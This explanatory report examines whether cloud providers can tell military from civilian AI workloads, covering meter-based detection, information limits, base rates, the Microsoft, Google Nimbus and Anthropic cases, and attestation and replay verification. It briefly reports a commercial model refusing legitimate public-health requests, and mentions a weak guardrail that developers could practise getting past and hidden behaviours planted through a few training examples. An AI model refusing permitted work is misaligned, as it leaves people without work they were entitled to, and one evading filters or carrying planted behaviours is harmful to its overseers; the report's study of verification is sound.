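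A site of this size with its own electricity meter should be easy to spot because a training site runs at nearly full power all the time. Most businesses close at night, so their average demand is about half of their peak. In a sample of real meter readings from 796 large buildings, only 6 had an average above 90% of their peak. Electricity companies already look for hidden sites in a similar way. Parshall estimates that, when theft was at its highest, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at about 4,000 sites, each using roughly as much as 16 chips. The local electricity company compared readings from different points on its network to locate these sites and cut the theft by more than 80%.

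Hiding the chips behind the meter of a larger business works better. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 sites in the United States use enough electricity to conceal 16 chips, so inspectors would have to visit some of them at random. If inspectors visit a share f of the possible sites and the operator uses n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

A training run of 10^26 operations over two years would need about 130 such sites. To have a 95% chance of finding one, inspectors would have to visit 2.3% of the possible sites in that time, or about 2,650 a year. A run a tenth that size would need only 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

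Searching electricity records for suspicious customers also affects innocent people. Sacramento's electricity company helped police look for cannabis growers by giving them lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued over the practice.

Parshall's method can find undeclared chips, but it doesn't show what they compute. It also works only for large enough groups of chips. At the same rate of power use, a single chip for the army's vehicle search would need about 1.6 kilowatts, little more than an average home uses. The calculations assume that the verifier can trust the electricity company's data. That is reasonable when a government looks for a private company's hidden chips, but a government hiding its own army's chips could put them on a military base and control the readings.

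## Why the type of a computation does not reveal its purpose

An army and a farm insurer can run the same computation, and when they do, a cloud provider can't tell them apart by measuring it more precisely. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one quantity reveals about another, sets an exact limit on what the provider can learn about a customer's purpose from the computation alone. Other facts about the customer can still hint at that purpose.

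### The argument in steps

A customer's purpose influences which computation it runs, since an army that wants to find vehicles will choose a model that recognises them. The computation then determines the readings, apart from chance effects such as a warm room. According to *CWD* (2022), a study of how to identify unknown programs on cloud computers, readings from a processor depend on the program, its input and the environment it runs in, such as the version of the operating system. The customer's purpose can affect the readings only by changing one of these. If P is the purpose, C the computation (program, input and environment together) and R the readings, the three form a chain:

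P → C → R

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(P;R) = H(P) − H(P|R)

H(P) is the uncertainty about the purpose before anyone looks at the readings, and H(P|R) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For any chain like this one, the data-processing inequality holds:

I(P;R) ≤ I(P;C)

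The readings can lose information that the computation held about the purpose, but they can't add any. A faster meter or a better classifier can bring the left side closer to the right side but never above it.

Suppose half of a provider's image jobs are military, so the provider starts with one bit of uncertainty about whether a given job is military. If 40% of the military jobs and 30% of the civilian jobs are training, a detector that recognises training perfectly removes about 0.008 bits of that uncertainty on average, or less than 1%. If the two shares are equal, it removes none.

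The army's computation differs from the insurer's because their pictures differ. But the chip does almost the same arithmetic on both sets, so the readings differ very little. Where the pictures are also similar, even opening the files doesn't help the provider tell the two uses apart.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach the same conclusion about a much more powerful instrument, a proposed security processor attached to each AI chip that could check and restrict what the chip runs. They doubt that it could block malicious use in general, because maliciousness is "not an intrinsic property of the computation itself" and usually depends on what people do with the result. For instance, a search for weaknesses in a computer system is useful to both its defenders and its attackers. Aarne and Petrie also consider a chip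 that would shut down if it detected that it was flying a military drone. They write that it could hardly detect that it was controlling a drone at all, much less whether the drone was "dropping packages or bombs". A trusted third party could supply the missing context, but would then have great power over everyone's computing.

### Translation, satellite pictures and supplies

Translation is a common military use of commercial AI. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) quotes an Israeli intelligence officer who said that the army used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance. A newspaper could use the same speech model to work through leaked recordings. Readings from the chips running the model would depend mainly on the amount of audio received and text produced,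 which vary as much between newspapers as between a newspaper and an army. The military purpose became clear only later, when the army could compare the translations with its in-house targeting systems.

Suppose a grain trader and a navy buy the same commercial satellite picture of a port and use the same model to count the ships in it. The trader wants to know how much wheat will reach the market, and the navy wants to know which berths are full. The program, input and output are the same, so I(P;C) is zero for these two jobs and, by the inequality, so is I(P;R). An inspector who copied everything on both machines could not tell the jobs apart.

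In logistics, a customer can also remove the evidence. A supply planner chooses how many tonnes, x_ij, to send from each depot i to each destination j, at a cost of c_ij per tonne, so as to

minimise Σ c_ij × x_ij

while every destination gets what it needs and no depot sends more than it holds. A relief agency could use this calculation for flour and an army for artillery shells. If the army replaces "shells" with "item 14" and the names of its bases with numbers, the answer stays the same and the job takes no longer. A customer that hides training has to give up speed, but the army can hide the purpose of its supply planning for free.

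General-purpose models increase the overlap between military and civilian work. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) argues that they make it cheap to move from one field to another, so a customer-support model can be used to analyse intelligence, and one trained for medical diagnosis can help sort the wounded on a battlefield. Hickey thinks computing power offers a better chance of telling civilian from military work than the other two main inputs, data and algorithms, but adds that machines reserved for climate models could also run simulations for military planners. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls the military and civilian applications of general-purpose systems nearly indistinguishable.

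### Clues outside the arithmetic

Some military goods differ physically from the permitted goods they resemble. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. Moscow's banned SS-20 and permitted SS-25 missiles looked the same from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons because they carried different arrangements of warheads. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable physical test for harmful AI. The grain trader's ship count and the navy's have no such internal difference to measure.

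A closer parallel dates from the 1990s, when American officials visited foreign buyers of exported supercomputers to check how the machines were used. *Export Controls* (Johnson 2000), Senate testimony from Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported that the visits confirmed where a machine was but did not verify its use. Energy Department officials said that buyers could easily conceal the use, and that reviewing a computer's internal data would be costly and intrusive and would need experts. Computing speed did not reveal the use either, because a list attached to the testimony puts weather forecasting, advanced aircraft design and the effect of explosions on underground structures in the same speed range.

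Inspectors therefore looked at the computers' surroundings. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) describes instructions to ask who had remote access and for what purpose, whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site, and whether a military organisation appeared to own or run the place. Inspectors had completed visits for 104 of the 390 computers exported in the first year of the scheme, and reported nothing inconsistent at any of them. A further check, still unfinished at the time, suggested that a distributor had sold two machines to a military user, but this did not show what the machines were calculating.

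A cloud provider has several similar clues. They don't contradict the inequality, because purpose affects them in ways that don't depend on the arithmetic on the chip.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who described Defense Llama, also list ChatBIT, a military command system from China's People's Liberation Army. A provider that found such a model on its managed training platform would have good reason to ask questions, but it would have to recognise the file, because a chip does essentially the same arithmetic for a fine-tuned model as for the original. File names are poor evidence too. *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* (Jakobsche and Ciorba, 2024) describes job names and resource use as often unreliable for finding programs on supercomputers that depart from their approved purpose. It instead compares the program files, using fingerprints that are similar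 for similar files. This could identify a known targeting program, but the army's vehicle search may use a standard program.

Repeated sign-ins from a naval base are good evidence of a naval customer. Strict security is weaker evidence of a military customer, since banks and drug companies also isolate their systems.

A surge in use when a war begins does not by itself show that a customer is military. The Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of October 2023, according to Mednick and colleagues. Its use of Microsoft's servers rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war. Microsoft already knew that this customer was an army. If the account's owner had been unknown, a sudden demand for Arabic translation that October could equally have come from a newsroom or an aid agency.

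Live video from many aircraft over a war zone would be a strong clue that a workload is military, but commercial satellite pictures would not be, because farm insurers buy them too.

Traffic to a defence ministry's network, or to software that controls weapons, is the most direct clue to how a workload is used. An army can weaken this clue by downloading the results to an ordinary office and passing them on from there.

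Research on side channels also shows that some of a job's content can leak through patterns in network traffic or hardware use.

Most of these clues are better evidence of who the user is than of what the computation is for. An air force may run its payroll and its targeting from the same building, so location can't distinguish them. The system that the workload connects to could, if the provider can identify it. Several clues together would justify asking the customer about the workload, but their absence proves little, because a customer can easily rename a file or send its traffic through another office. Hickey suggests that AI may make military activity easier to spot by finding patterns across many sources, but notes that it may also fill those sources with false information.

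### What an alarm would be worth

Suppose, generously, that a provider could detect military purpose as accurately as Rahman and Tajdari's detector identifies training. It would catch 98.9% of military workloads and wrongly flag 3.06% of civilian ones. Suppose also, for the arithmetic, that one workload in 1,000 is military.

Out of a million workloads, 1,000 are military, and the detector catches 989 of them. The other 999,000 are civilian, and it flags 3.06% of those, or about 30,569. That makes 31,558 alarms, of which 989, or 3.1%, are right. The general formula is

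share of alarms that are right = s × b ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where s is the share of military workloads caught, b is the share of all workloads that are military (the base rate) and f is the false-positive rate. People who look only at the 98.9% and expect most alarms to be right commit the base-rate fallacy.

The table keeps s at 98.9% and varies the other two.

| Share of workloads that are military | Alarms right at a 3.06% false-positive rate | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
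|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 78% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 9% | 50% |

For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate. If one workload in 1,000 is military, the 3.06% rate would have to fall about 31-fold. For nine alarms in ten to be correct, it would have to fall about 280-fold, to 0.011%. Catching more military workloads would hardly help, since at the current false-positive rate only 3.2% of alarms would be correct even if the detector missed none. A stricter cut-off might be worthwhile even if it missed more military workloads. If it missed half of them but wrongly flagged only one civilian workload in 10,000, 83% of its alarms would be correct.

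The other way to make screening workable is to apply it to fewer customers. If identity checks picked out a group in which one workload in ten was military, 78% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Most of the improvement would come from the identity checks, which would raise the odds that a workload is military from 1 to 999 to 1 to 9, a factor of 111. An alarm from the detector multiplies the odds by 98.9 ÷ 3.06, or about 32. A provider could also require a second clue before acting on an alarm. If sign-ins from a particular region were ten times as common among military customers as among civilian ones, and the detector's errors were unrelated to region, about 24% of alarms on accounts with such sign-ins would be correct, even without the identity checks. Running the same detector twice would not help in this way, because it would probably repeat its mistakes.

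Staff would still have to investigate every alarm, without knowing why the detector raised it. At half an hour each, 31,558 alarms would take nearly 16,000 hours, about a year's work for nine people. Staff would have to establish each workload's purpose from contracts, customers' answers or customers' data, the same sources the provider would need without the detector. The detector would also put about 30,600 civilian workloads under suspicion.

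Real detectors recognise training, so they would be far worse at identifying a job's purpose. In the earlier example, 40% of military jobs and 30% of civilian jobs were training. If a provider flagged every training job, a flagged job would have a 0.13% chance of being military, compared with 0.1% for any job.

### Research on detecting purpose

No published study appears to have tried to separate military from civilian workloads using hardware readings, and searches of arXiv turn up none. The closest work tries to detect misuse of supercomputers. *Fingerprinting Anomalous Computation with RNN for GPU-accelerated HPC Machines* (2019) presents a classifier that separates authorised programs from the malicious or for-profit programs that attackers run. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) uses power readings to identify what people run, and mentions users who abuse the machines for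 personal gain. Both approaches rely on different programs leaving different patterns, so they would not distinguish military from civilian users running the same program.

Research on AI governance has mostly focused on identifying a computation's type rather than its purpose. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists workload classification as an unsolved problem and calls for methods that protect customers' privacy and work even when workloads are deliberately disguised. The uses it describes include reporting large training runs, tracking trends in computing power use and keeping audit trails for powerful models.

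Testing a detector of purpose would require labelled examples, which armies have little reason to supply. Even with examples, a high score could mislead. Suppose a classifier correctly sorted 95% of 1,000 jobs, half from one army and half from farm insurers. It might have learned only that this army rents older chips or works at night, and it could fail on another army's jobs. A fair test would have both groups run the same models on similar inputs, on the same kind of chip and at the same hours. By the data-processing inequality, a classifier given only the chip's readings should then do little better than guessing.

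## Cases in which a provider's military customers came under scrutiny

Providers have sometimes found out what a military customer was doing, though not by measuring the computation. Microsoft and Google sold cloud services to Israel's government and armed forces, and Anthropic supplied AI models to the US defence department. All three companies knew who their customer was, but not necessarily which military work it was doing. Identifying that work is harder than telling a military customer from a civilian one, because permitted and forbidden work come from the same organisation, perhaps through the same account and on the same machines.

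### Microsoft and the archive of phone calls

Israel's defence ministry bought software, professional services, cloud storage and AI services such as translation from Microsoft. After press reports about the war in Gaza alarmed some of Microsoft's staff, the company interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm. In May 2025 it reported that this first review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the terms of service (Microsoft, 2025). It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what happened in the Israeli government cloud, which other companies supplied.

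A joint investigation by The Guardian and two other outlets contradicted this in August. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on internal Microsoft documents obtained by The Guardian. Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate, customised area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Engineers from Microsoft and the unit had worked on the design since early 2022. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

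The leaked figures show how little a storage record reveals without such sources. By July 2025 the Israeli military held about 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, which the reporters equated to roughly 200 million hours of audio. The number of hours is a conversion at about 128 kilobits a second, a common rate for compressed music, not a count of recordings. The same volume could hold drone video or office backups. The reporters also could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units buy cloud services from Microsoft.

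Accounts differ on how much Microsoft knew. A Microsoft spokesperson told the reporters that the company had been unaware of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit was on cybersecurity. An intelligence source said that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had heard that the unit's servers were full and that the files were audio, and could easily guess the rest from that. The Israeli military said after publication that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found next.

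The new allegation concerned mass surveillance of civilians, which Microsoft's standard terms prohibit. The company hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, told employees that the reviewers had examined the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not the ministry's content. They found evidence supporting "elements of" the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian had sources with information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments.

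Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some storage and AI services, and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the ministry had a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. Microsoft did not announce that it had confirmed what the stored files contained. A company can restrict a customer's service because its own billing records match an allegation, though a prosecutor would probably need more evidence.

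The response was also more precise than expelling a customer, which Heim and colleagues described as the tool providers can readily use. A subscription is a billing unit, and a provider can switch one off and leave the customer's others running. This only works if the customer keeps the forbidden work in subscriptions the provider can identify.

Microsoft's first review may have missed the archive partly because of the company's own staff. Arab News, relaying The Guardian, reported that the May finding had relied on assurances from employees in Israel, and that executives at headquarters had begun to doubt them and to wonder whether some of those employees had put loyalty to their country first. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* later reported that the subsidiary's general manager had left after an internal investigation into its work with the ministry, and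 that Microsoft France had taken over its management.

Cutting off the services may not have harmed the unit much. Within days of publication, Unit 8200 appears to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands, and intelligence sources said it was going to Amazon's cloud, according to The Guardian's reporting in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to a request for comment. Lawfare cites Israeli news outlets in which military officials said the unit had expected the cutoff and backed up its data.

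Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 without changing its factual findings. It promised stricter reviews before signing national security contracts, a closer look at how it manages employees' security clearances abroad, periodic policy reviews, more guidance for staff and an anonymous channel for reporting concerns. None of these measures involves looking at customers' content or at readings from the machines. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance* (2026) reports that shareholders had rejected a proposal the previous December to assess how well the company's human rights checks worked.

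### Google and Project Nimbus

Project Nimbus is an Israeli government cloud contract that Google and Amazon won in 2021. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) quotes an internal warning from January 2021, before Google signed, that the company would have "very limited visibility" into the use of its services. Google also could not restrict which services and information the government, including the defence ministry and the security agency Shin Bet, moved to the cloud. Customers could use the services for any purpose that did not break the laws applying to them.

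A second internal report, written after Google won the contract, examined the company's ability to enforce its rules. If Google's terms conflicted with the government's requirements, the interpretation most favourable to the customer would prevail. Israel could extend the contract for up to 23 years, and Google would have little ability to leave. A lawyer from Israel's finance ministry had told reporters that the tender requirements did not allow a provider to end the service.

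The contract also provided for a "Classified Team" of Google employees, all Israeli citizens with security clearances, who would receive information from the government that they could not share with the rest of the company. The team could help protect the system from attack, but it could hardly tell Google's management about a forbidden use it had learned of through classified information.

Google disputes that this lets the customer use the service however it likes. It has said that Israel must follow its acceptable use policy, and that Nimbus is not meant for secret or very sensitive work, or for military work connected with weapons or spying. The internal documents partly support this, since they assign unclassified work from the defence ministry and Shin Bet to Nimbus and classified work to a separate contract. But Biddle (2024), in *Israel’s leading arms makers required to use Google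 & Amazon cloud services*, reported that the ministry and the armed forces are both Nimbus customers, and that the state had obliged leading weapons makers to buy cloud services from Google and Amazon. An arms maker's unclassified work could range from payroll to a parts catalogue for missiles.

These files show what Google expected to be able to see, but not what it has learned since, and they do not identify a particular forbidden use. A consultancy Google hired to vet the deal advised withholding machine learning tools from the Israeli military, yet by 2022 the defence ministry had access to Google Cloud's full range of AI tools, according to The Intercept. Google declined to answer the outlet's questions about what it could see and repeated an earlier statement that nothing about the contract had changed.

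Unit 8200 may have moved its archive of recordings to Amazon. If Amazon now holds them under the Nimbus contract and accepted the same terms as Google, it would have much less freedom than Microsoft had to switch the service off.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the US defence department

The American dispute produced the most detailed public record of what a model's developer can see once a military customer is running the model. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a special version, Claude Gov, on partner companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov's usage policy permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence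 collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition. Once it had handed the model to the department or a main contractor, it could not read prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the program could not block anything. Anthropic therefore relied on the customer's promise to observe the two limits. The ordinary commercial version of Claude does have safeguards that can intervene, but they can also block legitimate work. In 2025 that version refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix.

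The dispute centred on one military operation, the capture of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) reported, citing two sources, that the US military had used Claude during the operation. A senior official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether its software was involved. According to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*, the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a defence software company, but could not establish what Claude had done. The Journal's sources said that an Anthropic employee had put the question to a counterpart at Palantir.

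Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth that the company had raised no concerns with Palantir and had not discussed the matter beyond routine conversations, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). The department told the court that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the raid. The California court noted that the record did not show whether the executive was asking about Claude's ability, the law or ethics, and that Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic did not object. The order gives no indication that the raid crossed either of the written limits.

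#### Who decides on a forbidden use

By then the two sides were already arguing over the limits themselves. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data on Americans. Hegseth maintained that no company should dictate how the department makes operational decisions, and that other vendors had never raised such concerns.

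Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a prohibition. He later described this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. The department's objection to calling is understandable if the call would come in the middle of a battle, but for a company that sees no prompts, such a call would be one of the few ways to learn of a forbidden use before it happens.

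Anthropic refused the department's final terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Congress created that label with hostile saboteurs in mind.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. In an internal memorandum that the press later published, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". That is a rival's opinion, and the court mentions the agreement only in passing, without ruling on it or setting out its terms. A safety layer is usually software that screens the requests a model receives and the answers it gives. OpenAI could use it to check a limit only if its staff could see what the software flagged, and that access was missing in Claude Gov. Under Hegseth's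 January order, any limit in the contract would also have to be compatible with permission for every lawful use.

#### Where the cases stand

The government defended the supply chain designation partly by arguing that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. It later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the designation violated the governing statute. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal.

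That did not settle the matter, because the department had used two laws. Anthropic (2026) challenged the second designation separately in the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld it on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The vote was two to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued integration into its systems as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged on 20 November that the court would probably agree. In the meantime, the appeals ruling allows the department to exclude Claude from its supply chain, even though Anthropic won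 in California.

### What exposed each use

| Kind of evidence | Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Google and Nimbus | Anthropic and the US defence department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalism | Revealed an archive that Microsoft's first review had missed | Revealed the limits on Google's oversight, but no particular use | Revealed that the military used Claude in a raid, but not how |
| Staff and insiders | Described the archive to reporters; executives reportedly came to doubt what staff in Israel had told the first review | A cleared team could learn things it may not tell Google | An employee reportedly asked Palantir about the raid |
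| Contract | Forbade mass surveillance and let Microsoft suspend services | Reportedly prevented Google from restricting what the government moved to the cloud | Forbade two uses that Anthropic could not check |
| Business records | Confirmed storage in the Netherlands and use of AI services | Recorded what Google expected before signing | Documented the negotiations, not the use |
| Content | Microsoft chose not to open it | Google expected to see very little | Anthropic could not read prompts |
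| Technical monitoring | Not part of the published findings | Not part of the published findings | Produced risk scores that Anthropic could not see |

Journalists did the most to expose these cases, but a provider cannot rely on the press to investigate its customers. Reporters found Unit 8200's archive only after insiders talked, more than three years after engineers began designing it. Other military projects may have had no such insiders, so the published cases are weak evidence of how often a forbidden use goes unnoticed.

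A provider's existing bills and emails can become evidence once a specific tip shows it what to look for. Microsoft examined company documents in both of its reviews but reached different results, and it said that the August reporting had supplied "additional and precise allegations". Storage in the Netherlands would have looked like any other large customer's storage until someone said that it held phone calls.

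The contracts mattered most after the customers' uses were reported. Microsoft could act on partial confirmation because its terms forbade the use and allowed it to suspend the service. If The Intercept's account of Nimbus is right, Google might have been unable to do the same even with full proof. Anthropic kept its prohibitions, so the department turned to other suppliers.

Reading content would have helped with some of the limits more than others. Microsoft could have sampled the recordings to learn whose calls Unit 8200 was storing, and prompts could show whether an agency was feeding Americans' messages to Claude in bulk. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare is harder to check because it depends on whether a person decides on each strike. A prompt log might contain a list of targets but not show whether an officer approved each strike, since officers may give that approval on another system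 or over the radio.

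## Proving what ran without showing the data

In the disputes above, companies often had to take someone's word for what a customer was doing. Anthropic relied on the defence department's promise to observe two limits, and Microsoft's first review relied partly on assurances from its own staff. Customers who want to be believed can offer better evidence. Many data-centre chips can sign a statement about the software they are running, and some mathematical proofs don't require trusting the hardware. These methods all need the customer's cooperation, so they help an honest customer under suspicion more than they help a provider looking for a dishonest one.

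### Attestation step by step

Suppose a company runs a chatbot on a rented machine and promises that a published safety filter checks every answer. Its users cannot see inside the machine. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that lets users check the promise by attestation, a statement signed by hardware about the software it is running. The process takes four steps.

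1. During production, the manufacturer gives the hardware a private key, a secret number for signing messages. It publishes a matching public key, with which anyone can check the signatures. Nvidia fuses keys into its H100 chips for this purpose, according to Ansari.
2. When the machine loads a program, the hardware calculates the program's hash, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. This hash is the measurement, m.
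3. For a request x and an answer r, the program calculates a second hash, d = Hash(x, r). The hardware signs m and d together, and the result is the attestation report.
4. The verifier checks the signature, compares m with an approved list (here, just the hash of the published program) and recalculates d from the request and the answer.

A model can go through the same steps if the program also hashes the file of parameters that it loads.

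Jin and colleagues tested the system by altering a line of the filter's code, a byte of the report or the answer. The check caught the change in all 210 trials. The filter and the chatbot took 34% longer on average to run in the protected environment. Producing a report added about a tenth of a second, and checking one took five thousandths of a second.

A hash of a model's parameters reveals a change that readings from the chip would miss. If the army fine-tunes its image model on pictures of tanks, the chip does the same arithmetic as before, but the hash is completely different. The mismatch doesn't show what changed, since a botanist's version of the model, fine-tuned on orchids, would also fail the comparison.

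The verifier therefore depends on its approved list. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that an attestation is only as strong as that list is up to date. Every software update produces a new hash, so someone has to inspect each version and add its hash to the list.

The verifier also has to trust whoever holds the signing keys. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that nothing in the design would stop a manufacturer working with a spy agency from producing valid reports for a fake machine. In the chatbot experiment, Amazon's cloud platform signed the reports, which is reasonable for users who distrust the chatbot's developer but useless to an inspector who distrusts Amazon.

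A valid report doesn't show that the program works well. One of the filters in the experiment caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged as unsafe were harmless. Users need the filter's code to check the hash, so a malicious developer can study the code and practise getting past the filter. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

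### Encryption that blinds the provider

Encryption usually protects data on a disk or in transit, but a program has to decrypt the data to work on it, and the machine's owner could copy it then. Confidential computing prevents this by having the hardware encrypt the customer's part of the machine with keys that the provider never holds. Attestation lets the customer confirm that this protection is on before sending any data.

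Early versions of confidential computing on AI chips left some data unencrypted. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 encrypts its traffic with the main processor, but not its own memory or its direct links to other H100s. The next generation of chips encrypts both. In April 2026, Ansari still described the technology as limited to one chip at a time, but two months later *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reported tests on eight B200 chips in one machine. Serving a model was 1–3% slower with the right settings and 30–40% slower with poor ones. Training was 10–13% slower because the chips had to encrypt everything they exchanged. The tests did not cover jobs spread over several machines, which is how companies train the largest models.

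The overhead is low enough that a hospital or an army could easily leave the protection on. The provider could then no longer copy the customer's memory, so it could not read the kind of code and data that revealed the Russian drone project to Anthropic. Nvidia's profiling tools also stop tracing the chip's work in detail, to avoid leaking protected data. The provider can still count chips and hours, and power probes should still work because encryption barely changes energy use.

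In return, the customer can prove chosen facts. Normally the customer asks for a report to verify the provider's machine. Under a rule on use, the provider or a regulator would instead ask for a report on the customer's software. The hospital can send one and keep its patients' records hidden. The army can refuse, and its refusal is weak evidence as long as thousands of ordinary customers also decline. A provider could require attestation from everyone who rents its machines, but customers who write their own software would then need approval for every change.

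Researchers have broken some of these hardware protections by attaching devices to machines they physically controlled. Manufacturers do not intend the protections to withstand active physical attacks, according to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which proposes adding a signed certificate that the machine is in a cloud provider's data centre. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also expects guarded data centres to resist such attacks better. Relying on the data centre's security works if an inspector suspects a tenant, who never touches the machine, but not if the inspector suspects the operator, who employs the guards.

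### Running the work again

A verifier that doesn't trust the hardware can repeat some of the work on its own machines and compare results. This is hard because computers round numbers, so the order of additions affects the last digits. Chips add in whichever order is fastest, so the same job can give slightly different results. In an experiment by He and Thinking Machines Lab, a language model answered the same request 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely next word, and produced 80 different texts.

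Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found a way to make the comparison anyway. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of one) a score ℓ_i. The software adds random noise g_i, scaled by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

token = the i with the largest ℓ_i + T × g_i

If the operator and the verifier start from the same random seed, they draw the same noise, so only rounding can make their token choices differ. More than 98% of tokens matched. When an operator secretly used a version of the model with coarsely rounded parameters, which needs less compute, the test distinguished it from the real model almost perfectly after 300 tokens. The verifier can process a finished text three to five times faster than the operator generated it.

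The method proves that the sampled answers came from the declared model. It works with existing software, and the code is public. The verifier has to trust only its own computer, but it must have the model and read the prompts and answers, which would be a problem for the hospital.

Training can be checked in a similar way. In the system that Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, describe, a company that fine-tunes a model for a client records a hash of every step and regularly saves a complete copy of the training state. After the company has sealed these records, a random draw picks the steps to check. The auditor loads the last saved copy before each one and repeats the work from there. If k of N steps are false and the auditor checks s of them directly, the chance of picking at least one false step is

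P = 1 − C(N − k, s) ÷ C(N, s)

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps from N. With 200 steps and 10 checks, the auditor has a 5% chance of picking a single false step, 23% if there are five and 41% if there are ten.

Starting with the steps that had unusual readings cut audit time by 49% and 67% when the company had cheated by changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. When the company had skipped updates, the affected steps rarely looked unusual, and the audit took 38% longer than one with purely random checks.

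An auditor who sees the training data could catch an army that declared a fine-tuning job on orchids but used pictures of tanks. However, this requires the army to reveal its data. Ansari describes a compromise proposed by Shavit, in which both sides agree on a neutral group of computers to run the checks, but rates it as needing more research.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, went furthest towards a complete check. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters using software that fixes the order of every addition, which slows training somewhat. Anyone can repeat any step on an ordinary computer and get a bit-for-bit identical result. Many volunteers can divide the run among themselves and check all of it, which matters because a few training examples may be enough to plant a hidden behaviour that random checks would miss. However, this approach requires everything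 to be public, including the training data.

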